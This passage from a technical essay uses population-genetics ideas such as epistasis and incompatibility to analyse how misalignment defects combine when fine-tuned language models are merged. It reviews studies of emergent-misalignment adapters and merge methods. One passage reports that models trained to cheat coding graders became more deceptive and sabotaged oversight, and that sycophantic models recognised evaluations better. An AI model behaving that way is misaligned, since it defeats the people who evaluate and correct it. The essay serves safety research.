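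The control is to analyse the scores themselves and to recalculate the interaction at several thresholds. Zhou and Rodolà repeated their main analysis at six combinations of alignment and coherence thresholds, and no comparison changed direction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that moving the threshold from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates but not the general pattern before and after fine-tuning. These results offer only limited reassurance, because an interaction among four models can change sign between thresholds even when a difference between two of them doesn't. Analysing the scores isn't a complete solution either. Nadaf found that his judge used only about ten different values, so a rate based on a threshold of 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score.

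If two defects together damage a model's ability to write, the misalignment rate may exclude its worst answers as incoherent, and the defects will look antagonistic. Experimenters should therefore report the share of incoherent answers for all four models. If people would reject a model for giving incoherent answers, experimenters should also count those answers when estimating fitness.

Adding two unrelated weight changes of equal size produces one about 1.4 times as large, which may do harm whatever its content. Averaging them instead halves each change. To control for both effects when testing defects A and B, experimenters combine each defect with a harmless adapter of the same size, then compare A plus harmless, B plus harmless, two harmless adapters, and A plus B. Zhou and Rodolà scaled their harmless adapters to match the size of the misaligned adapter in each part of the network.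 Domingues and colleagues made suitable harmless models for twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets by fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and seed. These models showed almost no misalignment.

The clean model should also be fine-tuned on harmless data, because harmless fine-tuning can raise the misalignment rate. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, describes models fine-tuned only on unusual but harmless preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. In the worked example, raising the clean model's rate from 2% to 5% would lower the log-odds prediction for a model with both defects from 48% to 26%. The actual rate of 30% would then be above the prediction, so the defects would look synergistic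 on the log-odds scale too.

**A and B may be the same defect.** A model with both would then only have a higher dose of it. Similar behaviour is weak evidence for or against this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On 168 unrelated prompts, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned, respectively, but separate mechanisms could also produce similar rates.

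A more direct control is to train a second, independent copy of A and combine it with the first. If A plus B behaves like A plus A, there is little reason to count A and B as two defects. Experimenters can also train a model on A and look for B's effects. When Nadaf trained a model on bad financial advice, his measure of misalignment on medical questions rose by 51 nats. Training on bad medical advice raised the same measure on financial questions by only 11 nats, so the overlap may be partial.

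Developers can make a double carrier, a model with two defects, by merging two single carriers, by training one model on both datasets together, or by training it on one dataset after the other. These methods are not interchangeable. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter, trained on two tasks at once, extracted a secret word from the other model in 23.7% of cases. Adapters trained on only one of the tasks reached at most 9.5%, and no merge of these single-task adapters exceeded 12.6%. An experiment about merging therefore has to use merged double carriers, because a jointly trained one would test whether the defects interact during training.

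Training in sequence can also confuse the comparison, because the second round can weaken or hide the first defect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that mixing harmful with harmless data, or adding harmless training afterwards, can produce models that pass the usual tests but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training. If B's training data hides A in this way, the two will look antagonistic. Experimenters can check for this by training in both orders and including cues from both datasets in the test prompts.

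### When a curve looks like an interaction

The judge's threshold is an example of global epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on the overall fitness of the background rather than on which mutations are present. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* describes how this can arise without any specific interactions, from a curved response to a hidden additive quantity alone. Suppose each defect adds 0.5 to a hidden quantity λ, whatever other defects are present. If harm is 1 − e^(−λ), one defect causes harm of 0.39 and two cause 0.63, which is less than twice as much. If harm is e^λ − 1, one causes 0.65 and two cause 1.72, which is more than twice as much.

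A single curve isn't the only possible cause. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, write a mutation's effect on fitness as

s = s_additive + s_genotype − c·y

where s_additive is its average effect, s_genotype depends on the particular mutations around it, y is the fitness of the background, and c measures the strength of global epistasis. They show that the last term appears when a mutation has many small, unrelated interactions with the rest of the genome. In a fit genome, more of these interactions than usual happen to be favourable. A new mutation reverses the ones in which it takes part, so it tends to do more damage there than in an unfit genome. Yeast experiments that they cite show this pattern for the average of 91 harmful mutations. It is a form of antagonism, because mutations cost less in genomes that are already unfit.

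Geneticists usually deal with curved responses by estimating the curve, straightening it and looking for interactions in what remains. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, did this for seven data sets in which others had reported interactions among three or more mutations. Five of the seven had curved scales, but significant interactions remained in all seven after the correction. However, *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that one can always rewrite specific interactions as a global curve and vice versa, so a good fit can't show which description is true.

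Selection acts on fitness, so synergy in fitness affects purging whether it comes from a curve or from specific interactions. Charlesworth's formula is itself a curve of this kind. But the curve has to relate the defects to fitness, not just to the reading on a measuring instrument. A threshold in the judge's score is an artefact if the judge is used only for research, but it is a real cause of synergy if developers use the same threshold to decide which models to keep. Synergy from a shared curve should also be more uniform than synergy from many unrelated interactions, and so more favourable to recombination.

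### A test on public collections of merged models

Public collections contain many merged models, and the model pages often name the parents. Researchers could measure a set of defects in these models, count each model's descendants and apply the variance test that Sohail and colleagues used on human and fly genomes. The test should give different results for additive, synergistic and antagonistic defects.

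| Observation | Additive | Synergistic | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of descendants lost through one more defect | The same however many defects a model already has | Larger in models with more defects | Smaller in models with more defects |
| Two defects in the same model | As often as chance predicts | Less often | More often |
| Variance in the number of defects, divided by the sum of the variances for single defects | 1 | Below 1 | Above 1 |
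| Effect of shuffling merges on the variance in the number of defects | None | Increase | Decrease |

The bottom three rows can't distinguish additive defects from defects that don't affect fitness. The number of descendants can, because additive defects reduce it.

Large samples are needed unless selection is strong. Suppose half of all models carry A and half carry B, independently, and fitness equals the safe-answer rate in the worked example. One round of selection lowers the variance ratio only to 0.97, and detecting that drop would take about 8,700 unrelated models. Under the ten-answer test, the ratio falls to 0.84, and about 300 models would be enough.

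Most merges average their parents' weights, so merged models inherit fractional doses of each defect. This doesn't change the ratio of covariance to variance between doses, because averaging unrelated models halves both. But researchers would have to estimate doses from behaviour, which isn't proportional to them. Averaging also never breaks up an association between defects, so only merges that inherit separate blocks of weights can test the last row of the table.

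Shared ancestry could mislead the test in either direction, even if A and B are independent within each of two equally large families of models. If each defect occurs in 40% of one family and 10% of the other, the variance ratio across the whole collection is 1.12. That looks like antagonism and is further from 1 than the 0.97 that selection produced. If instead A occurs only in one family and B only in the other, each in half of that family's models, the ratio is 0.67, which looks like strong synergy. Sohail's team encountered the first problem in human populations with subgroups.

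Chang and colleagues found that two models with the same base failed on almost the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 when the bases came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the runs used different data. A thousand descendants of one base therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent models would.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing models only within a family and by counting how often a defect arose independently instead of how many models inherited it. If the model pages don't name a model's parents, its behaviour may help trace its ancestry. Chang's team could identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from in 98% of cases, using its pattern of refusals on 50 random prompts. That would separate models with different bases, but probably not the many fine-tunes and merges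 of one base, whose patterns are nearly identical. Within such a group, researchers could compare defects with harmless habits, such as a preference for bullet points, much as the genome studies used synonymous variants. Common ancestry should affect harmless habits and defects of similar frequency alike, while selection against harm should affect only the defects.

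## How do defects combine in the merged models tested so far?

No merging experiment has yet shown clearly how two value defects combine. In the most informative one, merging two models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice produced a model that kept nearly all of their broad misalignment. The figures fit better with both parents having the same defect than with strong synergy between two different defects, each at half strength. If the parents did share a defect, the experiment provides no evidence about epistasis.

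### Merging misaligned models with each other

Zhou and Rodolà used adapters that other researchers had trained and released for studying emergent misalignment, as announced in the post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Each was available for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

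On each model, Zhou and Rodolà averaged the two adapters at seven mixing weights and counted misaligned answers to eight general questions. For comparison, they averaged the medical adapter with a harmless one trained on an unrelated task and scaled to the same size. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of a baseline rate. The baseline is the weighted average of the two parents' own rates when the partner was misaligned, and the undiluted medical adapter's rate when the partner was harmless.

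| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 84% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 51% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 30% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Two misaligned parents therefore passed on between 83% and 96% of their misalignment at every mixing weight. The variation within that range may be noise. Each setting had 480 answers, so a misalignment rate of 30%, for example, would have a standard error of about 2 points, or 7% of its value.

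The difference between the two kinds of partner is far too large to be noise, and the judge seems reliable enough to detect it. A second language model from a different developer scored 621 of the answers, and its verdicts agreed with the first judge's at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One human rater scored 62 answers, with a kappa of 0.80.

### One defect or two?

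Zhou and Rodolà don't discuss epistasis, so what follows is an interpretation of their figures and not one of their findings.

Suppose first that the medical and financial defects are separate. In an equal merge, each is present at half dose. Half a dose of the medical defect did almost nothing beside a harmless partner, and if the same is true of the financial defect, two nearly harmless half doses together did almost as much harm as a full dose of either. To put invented numbers on this, let each parent misbehave in 30% of its answers. Each half dose alone would then cause about 0.3% misaligned answers, so without an interaction the merge should reach about 0.6%. Its actual rate would be about 28%. That is extreme synergy, both on the scale of harmful-answer rates and on the logarithm of the safe-answer rate. (The log-odds scale gives no answer, because the unmodified models scored zero.)

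As explained earlier, comparing the merge with its full-strength parents confuses the interaction between defects with the dose-response curve of each one. Here it would give the opposite impression, that the defects are antagonistic, because two independent defects that each spoil 30% of answers should together spoil 51%, well above the 28% observed.

If both parents have the same defect, each contributes half a dose and the merge gets a full one. It should then be about as misaligned as its parents, and it was. This result provides no evidence about epistasis, because only one defect is involved.

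The similarity of 0.90 that Nadaf measured between bad-advice adapters allows a rough check of this explanation. If two shifts of equal length in a model's internal activity have a similarity of c, their average has a length of

√((1 + c)/2)

times the original, which for c = 0.90 is 0.975. The merge would therefore have 97.5% of a full dose. The medical adapter kept 78% of its misalignment at a dose of 0.9 on Qwen and 77% on Llama, so drawing a straight line from there to the full dose predicts about 94% for both models. Zhou and Rodolà measured 95% and 92%. The agreement is striking, though it may be partly luck, because Nadaf measured activity in only one model and the straight line is a guess about the curve.

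Geneticists face the same ambiguity in the complementation test, which crosses two strains with the same fault to find out whether their recessive mutations are in the same gene. If the mutations are in different genes, the offspring are normal, because each parent supplies a working copy of the gene that the other lacks. Offspring that get mutations in the same gene from both parents have no working copy and show the fault. The medical defect behaves like a recessive mutation, since half a dose does about 1% of the harm of a full one, and merging the two misaligned models produced another misaligned model. By the test's usual logic, the two models have the same defect. But the test has known exceptions, which are cases of synergy. In these, the mutations are in different genes and the offspring still show the fault, because they can cope with a reduced supply from either gene but not from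 both.

The two explanations have different consequences for purging. If the defects are separate and synergistic, inheriting blocks of weights might recombine them, and selection could then remove them efficiently. If the parents share one defect, neither has a clean version of the affected weights to pass on, so the children will tend to be misaligned no matter how a developer recombines the parents' weight changes.

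Merging three adapters could distinguish between the explanations. One merge would combine 40% of the medical adapter, 40% of the financial adapter and 20% of a harmless one. If both misaligned adapters carry the same defect, their doses add up to 0.8, and the merge should keep about 62% of the misalignment on Qwen, as the medical adapter alone did at that dose. A merge with 30% of each misaligned adapter and 40% of the harmless one would likewise have a total dose of 0.6 and should keep about 10%. If the defects are separate and don't interact, almost no misalignment should remain in either merge. If they do interact, almost any amount could remain, but it would match the single-adapter curve at every total dose only by coincidence.

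The experimenters would first need to measure how harmful the financial adapter is at each dose, because it withstands dilution better than the medical one. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed in 25% of a random adapter of the same size, the financial adapter on Qwen kept 87% of its broad misalignment and the medical adapter kept only 38%. On Llama the figures were 60% and 36%. Half a dose of the financial defect might therefore do noticeable harm on its own, in which case less synergy would be needed to explain the equal merge.

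The benchmark from Domingues and colleagues offers another way to check whether the medical and financial parents share the same misalignment, because it scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. It also leaves out test items from the subject a model was fine-tuned on, so a medical model doesn't score badly merely for giving bad medical advice. If the two parents had clearly different patterns of scores, at least part of their misalignment would not be shared.

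### Broad misalignment fades before narrow harm

A model trained on bad medical advice gives bad medical advice and also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà compared how quickly these narrow and broad effects faded when they mixed in a harmless adapter.

The study used matching questions to make the measurements comparable. The medical test moves each of the eight general questions into a medical setting, so a question about someone who is bored becomes one about someone who is bored in a hospital. No such test existed for finance, so the researchers wrote one in the same way before generating any answers. They advise readers who doubt the finance questions to treat the medical results as the main evidence.

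Broad misalignment faded faster than narrow harm as the harmless partner's share of the merge grew. On Qwen, when the partner made up 40% of the merge, the medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its narrow harm. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases and never significantly reversed. Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test on Llama with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners, bringing the total to 44 of 56 cases, again with no significant reversals.

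A developer who checks a merged model with general questions may therefore conclude that it is safe even though it still gives dangerous medical advice. Developers who choose parents for the next merge this way will select against broad misalignment but largely miss the narrow harm. The problem arises mainly when the faulty parent contributes more than half of the merge, because both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm had nearly vanished at equal shares.

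The partner's size also matters. When Zhou and Rodolà did not scale the partner to match the misaligned adapter, the mathematics adapter gave the same pattern, but the retrieval adapter removed both effects at only 10% of the merge. The effect of a 0.9 dose of the misaligned adapter can therefore vary greatly with the adapter that supplies the rest.

None of these merges contains two separate defects, so they provide no evidence for any form of epistasis. They do show that one defect can have several dose-response curves, depending on which harm is measured, so an experimenter has to choose a harm before testing whether two defects interact.

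### Merge rules and random pruning

Some merge rules are designed to prevent interference between the parent models. TIES discards the smallest weight changes, chooses either increase or decrease for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE-TIES drops changes at random before choosing the direction in the same way.

These rules removed more misalignment than a plain average did. With a 10% partner share on Qwen, a plain average left 85% of the broad misalignment and TIES left 48%, but TIES also removed more of everything else. When both methods kept 50% of the narrow behaviour, TIES (with a 20% partner share) left 26% of the broad misalignment and a plain average (with a 30% share) left 34%. TIES was slightly more selective, but most of its apparent advantage came from diluting the adapter more strongly. Plain averaging and DARE without the vote preserved the most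 of both the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment.

Zhou and Rodolà also removed parts of a misaligned adapter without merging it. Keeping the largest quarter of its weight changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm on Qwen. Keeping a random quarter preserved neither. Keeping a random 60% preserved about 30% of the narrow harm on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. They conclude that the narrow harm is stored redundantly in the adapter and the broad misalignment is not.

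There may be a simpler explanation. Removing a random 40% of the changes, without enlarging the rest to compensate, also reduces the dose to about 0.6. The random-pruning results follow the dilution results closely:

| Broad misalignment remaining | Random share kept | Same dose, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama, 75% | 36% | 30% |
| Qwen, 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama, 50% | 1% | 1% |

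Random pruning may be another way of diluting the adapter, and the narrow behaviour may survive at lower doses. Either way, the experiment concerns redundancy in the defect. The genetic argument that redundancy produces synergy is about redundancy in the safeguards that defects damage, which pruning an adapter does not test.

### An ability that no merge could assemble

Zhou and Rodolà also investigated why no merge of their single-task activation oracles, the adapters described earlier, could match the jointly trained one at extracting a secret word from another model. They looked for the weighted sum of the two single-task weight changes that came closest to the weight change from joint training. It accounted for only 37% of the joint change's squared size on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing different weights for every part of the network raised this to only 40% and 33%. Most of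 what joint training had added was therefore absent from both parents. Opposition between the parents' weight changes does not explain the failure, because those changes were almost unrelated, with similarities of 0.08 and 0.04.

They then tested the two pieces of the joint change separately on Qwen3-8B. The closest weighted sum extracted the word in 9.7% of cases, and the remainder alone never did. As they added the remainder back to the weighted sum, the rate rose almost linearly, reaching 23.7% with both pieces in place.

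This is synergy on the scale of success rates, because the separate effects predict only 9.7%. It shows that a weight change with no effect alone can have a substantial effect when combined with another. However, the pieces were split from a single adapter and had been trained together, and the behaviour was a useful ability rather than a defect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that two separately trained defects will interact this way in a merge. If anything, it suggests that synergy from joint training tends not to appear in merges.

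### One misaligned parent among aligned ones

Research on this question began with a more alarming result, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024). *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as showing that a misaligned model can compromise the safety of the aligned models it is merged with.

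Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, describe the study in two ways that cannot both apply to the same merges. They write that the merges were misaligned even when every parent was safe on its own, then attribute the effect to a single misaligned parent. The study's subtitle supports the second description. With only one faulty parent, the study can show how strongly a defect persists in a merge but not how two defects combine.

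This result seems to contradict Zhou and Rodolà, who found that merging with harmless partners almost eliminated misalignment. A likely explanation is that shrinking a weight change moves a model closer to its base, and some bases are safer than others. Zhou and Rodolà's adapters were added to models that already had safety training, so diluting the adapter restored safe behaviour. When the model's safety comes from the weight change itself, diluting that change removes the safety.

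*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) provides a clear example of the second case. Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and Hu and colleagues tried to correct this by merging each model with the base model it came from. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a test based on hateful language, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
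|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Giving the base model a 10% share in the merge removed about two thirds of the safety Gemma had gained from instruction tuning, and all of the safety Qwen had gained. Gemma's instruction-following score barely fell, from 77.1 to 76.2. In genetic terms, the lack of safety training was almost dominant, because a small share of the unsafe parent was enough to produce its behaviour.

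The size of the drop may depend on the test. Gemma's score stays between 43.2 and 43.3 for every mixture with up to half of the instruction-tuned model, which suggests that ToxiGen can't detect differences below about that score. All of the Qwen merges scored 1 to 2.5 points lower than their base on this test, although Hu and colleagues state that no merged model is less safe than its base. Like the study by Hammoud's team, the experiment varies the amount of one trait and provides no evidence for any form of epistasis.

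Hu and colleagues also amplified a weight change beyond full strength, and the instruction-following score fell from 75.4 to 10.3 as they raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 2. This may help explain Nadaf's result, in which four bad-advice adapters added at full strength did less harm than predicted. If the four adapters share a direction, adding them together is close to applying one of them at four times full strength. A model changed that much might lose the ability to give coherent bad advice, which would look like antagonism between defects.

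Since 2024, several teams have tried to preserve safety during a merge. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merges a fine-tuned model with a safety-aligned one only in selected layers. According to Roy and colleagues, it selects the layers whose changes point away from the safety-aligned model's, and it reduces harmful outputs with little loss of skill. Roy's team proposes another method, which pulls the merge towards the specialist parents but penalises changes in the directions that most affect alignment, with a further penalty if an alignment index falls below a target. They report improvements in five families of models. One of their measures is the alignment index that the method optimises, but toxicity and ratings from a language-model judge also improved.

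Both methods need a reference model that the developers already trust. They resemble crossing back to a healthy line, which breeders do to remove a fault. Crossing back works even if the defects have no synergy and breeders don't select for fewer defects.

### Combining traits that are known to differ

An experiment on epistasis needs two clearly separate traits. Choudhary and colleagues merged two such traits, although both were desirable rather than defects. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B model to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The two weight changes were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.011.

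| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% |

The merged model kept the refusal behavior but lost the grading behavior. Choudhary's team attributes this mainly to the size of the refusal training, which used about 29 times as many examples as the grading training and changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much. Size doesn't fully explain the result, though, because when they retrained the refusal model on the same number of examples as the grading model, a plain average of the two still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly and refused 58.8% of jailbreaks.

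This appears to be antagonism, in which one trait suppresses the other. A model that refuses a prompt also doesn't grade it, so refusal could hide a grading ability that partly remains. But the experiment did not average each model with a harmless partner, a control that would separate interaction from dilution. If grading collapses at half strength with any partner, dilution alone could explain the loss.

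The team also switched off attention heads, small units that relate parts of the text to each other, and found that grading needed 76 of the model's 104 heads and refusal needed 63, with 46 in common. Traits can thus depend on many of the same heads even when their weight changes are unrelated, so a child model that inherits whole blocks from each parent might not receive either trait intact.

Steering experiments have tested larger numbers of trait pairs. Steering pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answers, without changing its weights. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined 19 traits in all 171 possible pairs. The traits combined constructively in 64 pairs and destructively in 40, and one trait dominated the other in 67. All 40 destructive pairs were among the 120 in which the model had neither trait naturally but steering could induce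 both. Only 35 of those 120 pairs were constructive.

These results mostly suggest antagonism, especially for induced traits, which most resemble defects from fine-tuning. But they are weak evidence about merging, because the traits were generic and the experimenters steered at the maximum strength they had tested, where steering two traits at once may simply overload the model.

A theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why related and unrelated traits should combine differently. If a push already produces one trait and a second trait's push is added with strength λ, both traits appear once λ is at least 1 − α plus an error term, where α ≥ 0 is the similarity between the two directions. Unrelated traits need a strength of about 1, while traits with a similarity of 0.9 need only about 0.1 because the first push already supplies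 most of the strength needed. The theorem assumes particular conditions on a model's activity and does not cover averaged weights, but it fits the view that the medical and financial adapters survived averaging because they share a defect.

Work on ordinary skills gives a reason to doubt that the effects of separate defects will simply add up. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) forecasts how a merge will disturb a model by assuming that the effects of weight changes are linear around some starting point. Forecasts that started from the model receiving the merge closely matched the direction of the actual effect, with an average similarity of 0.95, but those that started from the shared base averaged only 0.12. Moving the starting point the same distance from the receiving model in a random direction made almost no difference (0.945), so the failure comes from removing that model's own fine-tuning.

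The effect of one parent's weight change thus depends heavily on whether the other's is already present, a dependence called epistasis. But the comparison doesn't show whether the interactions are synergistic or antagonistic on average. If defects interact as erratically, some pairs will probably be synergistic and others antagonistic, and Otto and Feldman showed that such a mixture makes recombination less favourable.

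Suitable pairs of defects seem to exist. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models that learned to cheat the grading on coding tasks (reward hacking) became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on bad advice did produce broad misalignment. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on sycophantic answers raised measures of untruthfulness, harmful compliance, deception and general misalignment by less than 5 points, so sycophancy seems largely separate from emergent misalignment. However, three of the four models tested also became significantly better at recognising evaluations, and may have behaved better as a result.

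Neither study merged its models, so neither is evidence for any particular form of epistasis. The next experiment could be to merge a sycophantic adapter with a bad-advice adapter, using the harmless controls described earlier, and score every merge for both kinds of misbehaviour.

Separating the two defects again by inheriting blocks of layers may be harder. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) constructs weight changes that make a model more malicious, more sycophantic or more prone to invent facts, and applies each to a chosen range of layers. On Llama-3.1, it applied the malice and sycophancy changes to the same six layers. On Qwen-2.5, it applied the malice change to eight layers and the sycophancy change to seven, with six in common. If fine-tuning puts these defects in similar places, a child that inherits those layers from one parent would usually get only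 that parent's defect. Producing a child with both defects or neither would require splitting the weights within a layer.

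## When do two sound models merge into a faulty one?

A merged model can have a fault that neither parent has. This happens when each parent's changes are harmless alone but harmful in combination. It is the extreme case of synergistic epistasis, because the separate effects predict no harm. Researchers have produced such faults in AI models by teaching the parents contradictory answers or by designing a parent to fail once merged. Gilestro looked for accidental faults in merges of models that had simply been trained separately and found none.

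### Incompatibilities between lineages

This problem arises in biology when separated populations interbreed. Suppose an ancestor has variant a at one site and variant b at another, and its descendants split into two populations. A replaces a in one population, and B replaces b in the other. Each new variant works well with the original variant at the other site, so selection opposes neither change. A and B first occur together in a hybrid, and if they are incompatible, the hybrid is unhealthy although both parents are healthy. Geneticists call this a Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility, and Gilestro gives the sterility of mules as an example. If fitness is 1 for the ancestor and both parents but 0.5 for the hybrid, the epistasis on the logarithmic scale is ln 0.5, or −0.69.

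The geneticist H. Allen Orr showed that the number of incompatibilities grows with the square of the divergence between two lineages. The reason is that incompatibilities involve pairs. If the lineages differ at K sites, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of differences, and if each pair clashes with a small probability p, the expected number of clashes is

pK(K − 1)/2

With p = 0.001, 10 differences give 0.045 expected clashes and 100 differences give about 5, so ten times the divergence produces 110 times as many expected clashes.

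Separately fine-tuned models are in a similar position, because each developer tests a weight change on the base model but not alongside another developer's change. If Orr's result applied to them, long separate training would make merging much riskier. A plain average might hide some of the clashes because it halves each parent's changes, but adding the changes at full strength would expose them.

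### Conflict and divergence in trained networks

Gilestro first simulated genomes with 20 sites and built-in incompatibilities. Hybrids were as fit as their parents while the lineages were still similar, but became less fit than the ancestor as the lineages diverged. This happened sooner when he included more incompatibilities. The simulation can't show whether such incompatibilities arise in neural networks, so he also trained pairs of small image classifiers and averaged their weights. He measured the error barrier, which is how much worse the averaged network performs than the original two.

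Since a mismatch in the order or scale of the hidden units can create a barrier by itself, Gilestro measured it again after matching up the units. For two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts, this reduced the barrier from 0.04 to 0.001. For two that had learned conflicting labels for the same images, it went only from 0.502 to 0.497, and the average was useless. As he raised the share of classes with conflicting labels, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. (His matching procedure may not find the best possible match, so 0.497 is an upper limit on the barrier that would remain.)

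He then trained pairs of classifiers to diverge without conflicting. Each network learned classes that the other lacked, and the two used different input conventions. Even when the networks had received 6.4 times as much training as the base, no barrier remained after he matched their units. Each specialist had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but the network made by averaging them scored 0.955 at every level of divergence he tested.

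Results were similar in language models. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite conventions for an ambiguous request, such as sorting a list when no direction is given. With full conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25. Specialists in separate skills merged without harm. Training them for 12 passes over the data instead of one raised the merged model's score on their tasks from 0.76 to 0.95. Gilestro acknowledges that other researchers have found that longer training harms plain averaging, so this result may depend on the tasks.

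Some error is unavoidable when parents contradict each other, because the merged model can give only one answer to each question. But a model that adopted one parent's convention should have scored about as well as that parent. The merged models scored lower than both parents, so averaging seems to have caused errors beyond the unavoidable ones.

This still differs from the genetic case, where both of a hybrid's parents meet the same standard, survival in their environment. Each of Gilestro's conflicting specialists meets only its own standard. He reports that he observed no incompatibility between changes that were harmless by a common standard.

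His results therefore give no reason to apply Orr's law to the amount of training. A similar law might still hold for conventions. Suppose the base model has no settled convention for 100 kinds of question, and each of two lineages picks k of these kinds at random and adopts one of two conventions at random for each. On average, both lineages will have a convention for k²/100 kinds, and they will disagree on half of these. They will have 0.5 conflicts for k = 10 and 2 for k = 20, so conflicts quadruple when k doubles. But if the base model already has a convention, a change in one lineage immediately creates a conflict with the other, so the number of conflicts grows roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

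### Predicting a bad merge from the parents

If merges fail because the parents give contradictory answers, it should be possible to predict the damage by prompting the parents. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of adapters, made under 13 training conditions with three random seeds each. In some pairs the parents learned contradictory conventions for the same prompts, in others they learned the same convention, and in others they trained for longer on unrelated tasks. Gilestro measured the merge penalty, which is how far the merged model scored below what the pair would reach if each parent answered the tasks it had trained for.

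The share of questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the penalty. Counting only confident disagreements gave 0.46, although Gilestro had expected a clearer improvement from excluding cases where one parent merely lacked the knowledge to answer. When he predicted each training condition from the others, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Neither the similarity of the weight changes nor the distance between them was detectably associated with the penalty. With so few pairs, though, the differences between the predictors were not statistically significant.

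The similarity of the parents' weight changes at first looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. Parents with more similar changes merged worse. But Gilestro's first set of pairs contained parents that had learned conflicting answers to the same prompts and parents that had learned unrelated tasks. Training on the same prompts makes weight changes similar whether or not the answers agree, so the conflicting pairs had more similar changes only because they shared prompts. When he added parents that had learned the same answers to the same prompts, their weight changes were similar but their answers didn't conflict, and the correlation fell to 0.03.

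### Other studies of interference

Three other studies from 2026 tried to explain why some merges fail. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged models fine-tuned on eight standard language tasks. The damage depended heavily on the task but hardly at all on the merge method. When they averaged all eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging sentence sentiment fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on a pronoun puzzle fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. The puzzle has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The merged model was probably reversing the answers or giving them in a form the test didn't accept, and conflicting conventions could cause either.

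For pairs of models, Cao's team found that the distance between the parents' internal states on the same inputs tracked the loss under four of five merge methods. None of their four measures of conflict between weight changes did so under any method. They also prove that if two parents' internal states are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's states must be at least Δ/2 from those of one parent, because no point can be closer than that to both. This limit doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy is lost.

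In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined 28 measures to predict how much accuracy each of 190 pairs of image classifiers would keep when merged. For pairs that included a task the predictor had not seen, the average correlation between prediction and outcome was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the merge method and the model. The most consistent warning sign was a large distance between the parents' gradients, which describe how further training would change each model. Unlike Gilestro, they found that a greater distance between the parents' weight changes was weakly but consistently associated with worse merges. Removing all measures of this kind lowered the predictor's correlation by only about 0.01, while removing the gradient measures lowered it by 0.13 to 0.15.

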